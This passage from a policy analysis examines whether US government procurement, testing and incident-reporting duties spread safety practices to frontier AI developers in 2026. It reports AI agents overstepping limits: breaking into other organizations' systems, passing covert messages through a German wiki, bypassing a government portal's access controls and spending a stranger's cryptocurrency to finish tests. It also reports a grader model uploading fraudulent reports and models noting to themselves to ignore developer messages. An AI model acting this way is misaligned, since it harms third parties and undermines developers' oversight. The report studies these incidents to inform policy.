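Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

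The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits poorly with the administration's denial that it was running a licensing system.

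In less than three weeks, the government made a frontier developer change safeguards for customers around the world. No purchasing rule on AI has had a comparable result. But the government used a legal order, so the episode isn't evidence that agency practices spread by example or through contracts. Anthropic also objected to the method, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

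The episode is also poor evidence for the value of government testing. US government testers had helped red-team Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the finding that led to the ban came from Amazon. The testers may have missed the technique, or seen similar ones and, like Anthropic, considered them minor.

OpenAI was also under pressure to cooperate, because a competitor had just lost its best product for two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a request they felt free to refuse.

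Critics with different politics concluded that the voluntary system was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes much the same argument. They are right about the pressure on developers, but the ban rested on export controls, not the June order, so the Commerce Department would keep that power even if Trump revoked the order.

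#### An industry standard for jailbreaks

The ban's more lasting effect may be a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which Anthropic began drafting afterward with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Developers had no such scale, which made it harder to agree on whether Amazon's finding justified a ban. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

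On this scale, the Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. The developers have an obvious interest in a scale that makes bans less likely, but they published an outline of the criteria, so a small developer or a critic can use them or point out what they leave out. If other companies adopt the scale, it will have spread from industry in response to government force, without any agency having used it first.

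### Can a company follow a standard it can't read?

The White House finished its voluntary framework at the end of July 2026 and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but has not published the text. Axios reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of who uses them.

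More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, according to Semafor. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, citing national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds.

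Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list of the records. They include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI developers naming partners that could have early access to a model. The first message is dated 25 June, so the government was clearing partners about five weeks before it finished the rules for doing so.

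| Part of the scheme | Who knows its contents | What other companies can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks | Officials with clearance | Nothing official |
| Threshold for a covered model | The same officials, and developers "as appropriate" | Nothing official |
| Framework | Officials and participating companies | Reports in the press |
| Trusted partners | Officials and the developers involved | Nothing official |

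Companies outside the process have almost nothing to copy, because a developer that wants to match the NSA's testing can't find out which tasks the benchmarks include or what score would be worrying. The precedents that spread furthest all had a public text. Anyone can read CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and a Californian builder could look up how many points a bike rack earned under LEED.

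Even a participating developer may learn little. If officials tell it only that a model is covered, it won't know which skill put the model over the threshold. It could narrow down the threshold by submitting several models, but this wouldn't tell its engineers how to improve their own tests. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at the labs don't have security clearances, which means many of those engineers also couldn't see the classified details.

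A reputation for government approval could spread more easily than the testing behind it. A bank might prefer a model that has been through the federal process without knowing what the process involves. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers worry about this. The framework appears to leave their models out, so customers may choose closed models that seem to have official approval. In that case, the framework would change what people buy without making open-weight developers test more.

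#### Sharing the result and keeping the secret

Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which methods officials worry about. Tillipman agrees that the tests should stay confidential, but objects to hiding the standard and to giving companies no real way to challenge a decision.

Classified knowledge about nuclear weapons can help improve a commercial AI product. Anthropic developed a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The classifier is meant to separate dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company was already using it on conversations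 with Claude. The company also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency.

This is the most promising way for a practice that depends on classified information to spread, because other developers can copy the method without reading that information. But each of them would need the agency's help, and one developer's plan to share an approach isn't evidence that others have adopted it. A small company outside the industry group would also be less likely to hear about the approach.

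Tillipman proposes a broader version for frontier testing. CAISI would publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, who could test models securely in different places. The NSA would keep the details of threats in a confidential annex. Developers that never sell to the government could follow the public part. CAISI would need more money and a firmer legal basis to run this system. But it already publishes some material that any developer can use, including a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

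## Would incident reporting by agencies and suppliers spread to frontier developers?

Government testers look for a model's weaknesses before anyone exploits them, while incident reporting deals with failures that have already happened. Frontier developers had many such failures in 2026. Their models broke into other organizations' systems during training and testing, and some of the victims found out months later. Federal contractors have had to report cybersecurity breaches for years, so their experience can help show whether a contractual duty to report changes what companies tell anyone besides the government.

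### Three reporting duties in cybersecurity

The Defense Department's standard contract terms require suppliers to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. According to Schoemaker, the duty covers any compromise that affects the supplier's information system, the data on it or the supplier's ability to do the work. The department doesn't publish the reports. A flow-down clause extends the duty to subcontractors that handle the same kind of sensitive information.

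FedRAMP's incident procedures give cloud providers even less time, requiring them to notify the affected agencies and CISA within one hour of identifying an incident. These notices aren't public either, and they concern services that hold federal information. If attackers break into a provider's separate commercial service, FedRAMP doesn't require the provider to tell its commercial customers.

The third duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, which applies whether or not a company sells to the government. It covers organizations in 16 sectors, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* explains. They will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and report a ransom payment within 24 hours. The act shields the reports from public-records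 requests, and CISA can publish anonymized findings from them.

Companies have no duty under the act until CISA's final rule takes effect, and the rule is late. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline in October 2025. It then planned to finish in May 2026, and later in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The White House received the rule for review on 1 October and still had it on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The final version may be narrower than the proposal, since many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organizations and reduce the burden. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) expect the meetings CISA held in June to offer clues about the changes.

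For now, federal civilian agencies are the only organizations that must report incidents to CISA. Everyone else can report voluntarily.

### Did contractors start reporting for their other customers?

Schoemaker writes that procurement rules have increased participation in incident reporting, but gives no figures and doesn't separate reports about federal work from other reports. The cost model described earlier suggests that most of the increase would be contract-only compliance. A supplier can treat federal customers differently from others at almost no cost (low *D*) by reporting only the incidents that affect federal data. Telling every customer about every incident could bring lawsuits and lost sales (high *q*).

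The history of CIRCIA fits this prediction. Agencies and defence contractors were already reporting their own incidents, and the government was encouraging other companies to do so. Congress still decided that it needed to mandate reporting. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the mandate to concerns that arose after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, when the government was relying on voluntary cooperation. This is good evidence that reporting had not spread across the market. It is weaker evidence about contractors, because many hospitals and power companies had no federal contract through which they could have picked up the habit.

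Under-reporting is hard to measure because no one can count the reports that companies didn't make. Some indirect evidence comes from a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, cited by Schoemaker, in which 70 percent claimed to comply with the department's cybersecurity rules but only 13 percent met the minimum. The survey covered security controls rather than reporting, but a company with poor security may never notice a break-in and so never report it.

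### Agencies have little AI reporting to copy

If agencies reported their own AI failures, developers could at least follow their example. But Schoemaker found that neither President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI nor the OMB guidance that followed gave direction on reporting harm from AI. M-25-21, which replaced that guidance in 2025, requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems, but its minimum practices don't include telling the public about failures.

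A federal civilian agency must tell CISA about a hacked chatbot by a set deadline, but M-25-21 sets no similar deadline for reporting a chatbot that gives wrong advice without being hacked.

Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. On 4 August 2026 it published an account of unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But OpenAI had published its first such account two weeks earlier and Anthropic had followed on 30 July, so the developers were probably the ones setting an example that summer, if anyone was.

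### What prompted the disclosures of 2026?

| Disclosure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| 21 July: OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face | An alert at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had announced a breach |
| 30 July: Anthropic's models had entered three organizations' systems | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Early September: OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki | Independent researchers and a Reuters report |
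| 9 September: a fourth Anthropic case, from January | A search for transcripts to give to an outside evaluator |
| 10 September: OpenAI's private notice to Australia about the Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of old training and test runs |
| 16 September: six more OpenAI cases, with a reporting framework | The response to the wiki case |

None of these explanations involves a government contract or an agency's example.

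#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI's models searched Hugging Face's servers for solutions to a difficult hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July without knowing whose software was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected the alert to the breach the next day, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

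Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it reported the incident faster than the Defense Department's rule would require. But it could have known much earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what that team had seen. A duty to report to the government can't help much if the people responsible for reporting haven't heard about the problem.

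*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. In one of the three cases Anthropic found, a Claude model had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. This is a clear case of a practice spreading between frontier developers in nine days.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for the nonprofit evaluator METR. These led them to a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It says it has notified everyone affected.

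#### The German wiki

OpenAI disclosed the wiki case only after outsiders had exposed it. Its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German coding wiki, which they used as a message board. Researchers called the Nightingale collective found the posts, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI explained that the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) reports that the researchers soon found traces of what appeared to be the same kind of activity elsewhere.

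OpenAI had classed the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted in ways its developer didn't intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that only the first kind of case came with a traditional response plan. This is the best sign that cybersecurity practice has influenced how developers report AI failures. That influence was limited, because the established procedure applied only when the failure looked like an ordinary break-in. Security teams everywhere use such plans, so there is no particular reason to credit federal contracts for it.

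#### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, but those are the cases that someone outside the company may urgently need to know about. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice.

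By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It added four of the cases that week. In one, an agent had got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model had found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June and spent money from it to finish a test, which OpenAI discovered in September.

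More recent cases seem to be coming out faster. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a 6 October incident in which a model OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI published the incident within ten days. One case is limited evidence, but it suggests that a written procedure with deadlines can speed up disclosure even when no law requires it.

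*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) observes that OpenAI can still keep cases to itself because the framework is voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations". If that happens, incident reporting will have spread from a developer to the government.

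### Why did Australia wait three months?

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. Documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes, show three separate delays:

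- **54 days to find it.** OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs.
- **29 days to report it.** On 10 September OpenAI sent an email to an address where the public can send security tips.
- **Nine days to pass it on.** Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach more than a week later.

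Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and notified the government in an unacceptable way, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

A 72-hour rule would have shortened only the second delay. Such rules usually count from when a company discovers an incident, so OpenAI's notice would have been due around 15 August, eight weeks after the breach. To shorten the first delay, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their running models. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluation and reinforcement learning traffic.

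The case also fits poorly with the cybersecurity precedents. CIRCIA and the defence rule require the victim to report, on the assumption that the victim will notice the attack. Here the victim noticed nothing, and only the company whose model had broken in knew. A purchasing rule would not have helped either. GSA's clause, which requires notice of material violations within 72 hours, would not have applied even if the portal had belonged to a US agency, because the agent was an internal model that OpenAI was running for its own purposes.

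### Laws that require developers to report

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act are laws that apply directly to frontier developers. The AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how developers can meet them. According to The Next Web, the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

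| Law | In force | Evaluation duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services (for urgent cases, an appropriate authority) |
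| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, much as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in New York's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Evaluate and red-team models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay", with the code's deadlines as a guide | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

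These duties apply more broadly than any purchasing rule described so far, because they cover models that a developer never sells to a government. SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send California a summary of their assessments of some risks from models they use only internally.

It is too early to say how well the laws work. New York can't have received any mandatory reports yet. California doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027, and the European reports go to officials rather than the public, so there is no official public count of incidents reported under any of the three laws. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach, after 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence.

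#### Most of the 2026 cases may fall outside the definitions

SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents, but not every case of model misbehaviour. They must report any harm caused by a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury that results from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

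The Medicare breach and the cryptocurrency payment injured no one and probably don't meet any of these conditions. The European code also doesn't cover the German wiki case, as The Next Web notes, because thousands of odd posts on a dormant site are neither a serious breach nor a serious harm. The Hugging Face breach is the most likely of these cases to require a report in Europe, because agents broke into another company's servers and took credentials.

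A developer could probably have complied with all three laws and kept most of OpenAI's 19 cases private. The laws still matter for the worst incidents, which companies have the most reason to hide. But they don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures.

Lawmakers could widen the definitions, but they could make them too broad. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model had left itself notes with instructions such as to ignore developer messages. If a developer had to report every such note within 72 hours, regulators would receive many reports they could do little about. It might be better to require reports of any unauthorized access to someone else's system, whether or not it causes harm, which would cover the Medicare breach but not the notes.

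### Why reporting spreads less easily than patching

Unlike patching, reporting an incident mostly helps others, who can check whether the same thing has happened to them. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had reported one, but OpenAI gained little from Anthropic's discovery.

A company that reports an incident risks legal trouble and damage to its reputation. After OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, the government set up an inquiry that will consider whether the company can face criminal charges. The inquiry may well be justified, and OpenAI's delay in reporting made matters worse. But a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that Australia might never have found out if OpenAI had said nothing.

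Reporting also makes careful companies look bad. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that doesn't search, and newspapers will count those incidents. This gives companies a reason to search less, as Sistany warned about patching.

Because of these drawbacks, a reporting duty in a contract is unlikely to spread beyond that contract. A developer can rerun an automated test with little effort, but each extra report brings its own legal risk, no matter how many the developer has already written.

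#### Would confidential reporting help?

A developer may be more willing to report an incident if the report can't be used against it. US cybersecurity law already partly works this way. A 2015 law gave companies liability protection when they shared information about threats with the government, and a separate programme can keep voluntary reports to CISA from public disclosure. Businesses evidently value the 2015 law's protection, since associations of infrastructure operators urged Congress in November 2026 to renew the law for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

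There is a little evidence that this could work for AI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in early 2026 and might not have shared under their own names. But METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

Experience in cybersecurity suggests that legal protection isn't enough without a duty to report. The 2015 law didn't require anyone to report incidents, and JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* describes CIRCIA as partly an attempt to fill that gap. CIRCIA requires companies to report but limits how regulators and courts can use what they submit.

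Confidential reporting can also delay other developers' response to an incident. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and might not have done so if that disclosure had gone only to a regulator. The regulator would have had to warn other developers quickly and in enough detail for them to know what to look for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. A regulator could use those records to write a useful warning without naming the company.

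A confidential scheme would also have to make sure the victim hears about the incident. Australia needed to know which portal the agent had entered and how, and an anonymized summary would not have included those details. The law could protect what a developer tells the regulator and still require the developer to notify the owner of any system its models enter, at an address that someone monitors.

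## What lets developers keep federal terms away from their other products?

A company can easily limit incident reporting to its federal contracts because it chooses which customers to tell. Whether a frontier developer can limit other federal terms to those contracts depends on how it builds its models. In the cost model described earlier, a supplier splits its products when a separate government version (*D*) costs less than extending the practice to all customers (*q*). Its profit from government sales (*G*) determines only whether it stays in the government market.

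### How much do governments buy from frontier developers?

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The actual payments may have been much lower, but the full amount spread evenly would be $25 million a quarter. That would be 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at $16.8 billion.

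Anthropic also sells to other agencies and to state and local governments. In March 2026 its head of public sector told a court that the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*).

A 40 percent discount from Anthropic implies a newer figure for government spending, about $670 million a year. The company's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced the discount for federal, state and local governments in October, and estimated that it would save them $1 billion. The offer runs until January 2029, according to GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list for AI products. Governments would pay the other 60 percent, or $1.5 billion, over those 27 months. But the agreement sets no minimum, so they could spend far less.

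| Measure of government business | Amount per year | Share of Anthropic's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the Pentagon agreement | $100 million | 0.15% |
| Public-sector revenue expected in March 2026 | Over $500 million | Over 0.7% |
| Spending implied by the October discount | About $670 million | About 1% |

The percentages compare each amount with four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. They would have been higher at the start of the year, when Anthropic was much smaller. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported annual revenue of $14 billion, and $500 million is 3.6 percent of that. Government sales may also have grown faster than the March forecast. Anthropic says use of Claude across federal civilian agencies rose about twentyfold in a year, although much of that use was almost free.

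Sacra, which researches technology companies, reports that no single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This limits the federal government's share to roughly 10 percent, though it could be higher because Anthropic may count each agency separately and some agencies buy Claude through cloud companies.

There is less information about the other developers. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* calculates that a $200 million government award equals 0.8 percent of the $25 billion a year that OpenAI was rumoured to be earning in early 2026. There seem to be no public figures for what Google or xAI earns from federal AI sales.

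The government is a far smaller customer here than it was in construction, so Simcoe and Toffel's green building results may not carry over.

#### Nearly free access

For about a year, several developers charged agencies almost nothing. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 through OneGov, its programme for negotiating one deal for the whole government. Within about two weeks, GSA had announced the same price for Claude and $0.47 for Google's Gemini. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people.

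Developers pay for computing power every time someone uses their models, so they probably lost money on these deals. In the cost model, *G* would have been negative, and a company interested only in immediate profit would have turned them down. The developers must have expected larger sales later or some other benefit.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since switched to charging for use, at discounts of 50 and 40 percent. In November 2026 Google and xAI still offered their products for $0.47 and $0.42 per agency, and both offers were due to end in early 2027.

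GSA could have asked for safety practices in these negotiations as well as low prices. Its announcement of the new OpenAI agreement mentions only one set of conditions, GSA's AI terms, which the agency says will "help safeguard government data" (GSA).

Bargaining may get harder. Tillipman argues that agencies come to depend on cheap tools and then can't easily switch, so "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said at the webinar where Tillipman also spoke that the government loses leverage when agencies negotiate separately. Both could be right, because a single negotiator has more power than dozens of small ones but loses some of it once millions of federal employees have built their work around a product. The discounts on the new deals suggest that GSA still had some leverage and used it to lower the price.

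### What differs in a government version?

The court order gives an unusually detailed account of a government version, because Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over how much control Anthropic had. National security agencies have used Claude Gov, a set of models made for them, since March 2025. It differs from the commercial version in several ways:

- **Hosting.** Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, which run it on their own systems. Anthropic can't change the model or shut it down after that. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to install it in place of the old one.
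- **Data.** Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts.
- **Monitoring.** Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.
- **Permitted uses.** The usage policy for Pentagon work allows offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and has fewer restrictions than the commercial policy.

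An incident in 2025 shows why agencies might want a different version. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because a model built for everyone flagged questions that are routine in public health. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access. As far as the order shows, they did not loosen the model for other customers.

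Many agencies use the ordinary commercial products. Anthropic's discount covers both Claude Enterprise, which companies also buy, and Claude for Government, which agencies can use for sensitive unclassified work. OpenAI sells agencies both its standard products and the separate FedRAMP versions described earlier.

These companies have therefore already paid much of the cost of splitting their products. When an agency asks for a new data rule or filter, the developer can add it to the existing government version, so *D* is only the cost of one more difference between the versions.

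### Which requirements can a developer confine?

A frontier developer normally trains one large base model at great expense, then makes different products from it through further training, filters and instructions. How far a federal requirement spreads should depend on which of these it changes.

| Requirement | What it changes | Cost of confining it (*D*) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an agency's data at the end of a contract | Government accounts | Very low | Contract-only compliance |
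| Block certain answers | A filter around the model | Low | Contract-only compliance |
| Record each step an AI agent takes | Software around the model | Low | Contract-only, unless other customers want it too |
| Train the model to refuse certain requests | A version of the model | Moderate | Depends on whether other customers would mind |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before any release | The shared base model | Very high | Company-wide adoption or leaving the market |

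GSA's AI clause consists largely of requirements like the first three. Some could still spread if extending them to other products costs little. Once a developer has built a feature that keeps a good record of an agent's actions, a bank might pay for it too. But the bank's demand would then be the main reason the feature spread, even though the federal contract paid for the first version.

Tests before release are different because developers have no practical way to confine them to federal products. No developer would train a second base model for a customer that brings in around 1 percent of its sales. If testers find that the base model can help someone build a biological weapon, that finding is relevant to every product made from it.

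#### Three ways around a testing requirement

A developer could keep a testing requirement from affecting its public releases if the contract required only that the models agencies buy have passed a test. It could release its newest model to the public untested and sell agencies last year's tested one, which would be easy if agencies accepted older models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal avoids this problem because it would make contracts conditional on an evaluation before release.

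A developer could also test the shared model but fix only the government version. If the test showed that the model was good at writing malicious code, the developer might add a filter for agencies and leave the commercial version unchanged. Only the testing would then spread to commercial products. To prevent this, the contract would have to specify what the developer must do about a bad result, and for which products.

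A developer's third option is to give up government business. When *D* is very high, the developer must either extend the practice to its other products or leave, so the small size of *G* begins to matter. Suppose a required test delayed a new model by 30 days and cost Anthropic 5 percent of its sales in that time. At its third-quarter rate of about $183 million a day, it would lose roughly $270 million. Three such delays a year would cost over $800 million, more than the $670 million that governments might spend under the new agreement.

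The 5 percent figure is invented, and the real loss could be close to zero if government testers worked at the same time as the company's own. The loss would also be smaller if competitors faced the same delay. But the calculation suggests that a slow test would be hard to impose through purchasing alone, and that a quick one would be much easier.

Requirements that change training are hard to confine to a federal product. If an agency required a developer to remove certain biology papers from its training data, the developer would have to train another base model to keep the change out of its other products. If drug companies wanted a model that knew the material, the developer would probably refuse the agency's demand.

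### Can agencies check what they ask for?

Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it without Anthropic's supervision. They test its security, give it prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses.

Other agencies are less well equipped. GSA offers them an evaluation suite through USAi, its AI platform, and its buying guide advises them to start with a small group of users and measure the results. That should show whether a tool saves time, but not whether the developer tested the model properly for dangerous capabilities. Judging that testing takes specialists whom most agencies don't employ. Many agencies don't even routinely check whether the technology they buy is accessible to people with disabilities, which is far easier to assess.

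An agency that can't check whether a developer meets a requirement has to accept the developer's word, as agencies did with secure software. The developer might then do the minimum even for the government version, leaving few safety practices to spread to other customers' versions.

Even good tests may not settle whether an agency can trust a model. In the lawsuit, the government said it feared that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. If the fear was sincere, officials didn't trust their own tests to catch such a change. The court doubted this explanation and noted that the evidence didn't show why testing wouldn't be enough.

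### Can agencies buy from someone else?

A requirement has more force if an agency can replace a supplier that refuses it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA immediately suspended the company's models on USAi, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Civilian agencies could evidently manage without Claude, at least for a while.

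The Pentagon had a harder time replacing Claude, and Trump gave it up to six months to stop using it. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time. A senior official told Axios that competing models "are just behind". Insiders quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) thought rivals might need months to come close to Claude for military use.

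Only a handful of companies make frontier models, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. If one company refuses a requirement, a competitor can take the contract, so each has a reason to accept. But if a requirement would burden all of them, they might all refuse, and the agency would have to drop the requirement or use weaker models.

#### Developers outside the federal market

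Purchasing terms do not directly bind a developer that sells nothing to the government. GSA's price list of AI deals includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI, but no Chinese developer. *G* is zero for a company like Z.ai, whose open-weight model CAISI assessed in July.

Testing requirements are hard to impose on developers of open-weight models, even when agencies use those models. A contractor can use an open-weight model without dealing with its developer, so the developer wouldn't lose a sale by ignoring the requirement. The government could bar contractors from using untested open models, and a developer that cared about its reputation might respond by having its models tested. But other users could still download the model if it didn't.

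### Is federal approval worth more than federal revenue?

Federal spending may understate the government's influence, because developers may value federal credentials, security clearances and political goodwill far more than the contracts themselves. TBR, for instance, thinks the $200 million award matters less to OpenAI than the chance to become the Pentagon's main supplier after Anthropic's removal.

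The near-free OneGov deals support this view, because developers accepted probable losses to get into government offices. Competitors also can't quickly get the same credentials. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance.

The best evidence comes from what happened after Anthropic lost the government's favour. Hegseth ordered defence contractors to stop doing business with the company, and its chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company estimated that only hundreds of millions in Pentagon revenue were at risk, so most of the predicted loss would come from private customers.

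Some of those customers did react. According to The Standard's summary of the court filings, the dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

Anthropic's executives had a reason to emphasize the damage, since they were asking a court to stop it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue passed $30 billion by 6 April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. But the court had suspended the government's measures on 26 March, so this growth doesn't show what would have happened if the ban had lasted. The court ruled in August that the measures were unlawful.

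These losses also followed a threat to punish companies for dealing with Anthropic, which is a much stronger measure than withholding a credential. A bank that avoids a blacklisted supplier won't necessarily pay extra for one with a federal certificate, and no one seems to have measured whether federal approval brings AI developers more private sales.

#### What have the developers done?

Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon show both the strength and the limits of the government's influence. The company agreed to remove most of its restrictions on military use. It refused to remove the last two, even though it risked losing a contract, its standing with the government and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in sales.

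The concessions also fit the cost model. Anthropic had already given the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers, and it was willing to loosen that policy further because it didn't need to change the rules for everyone else.

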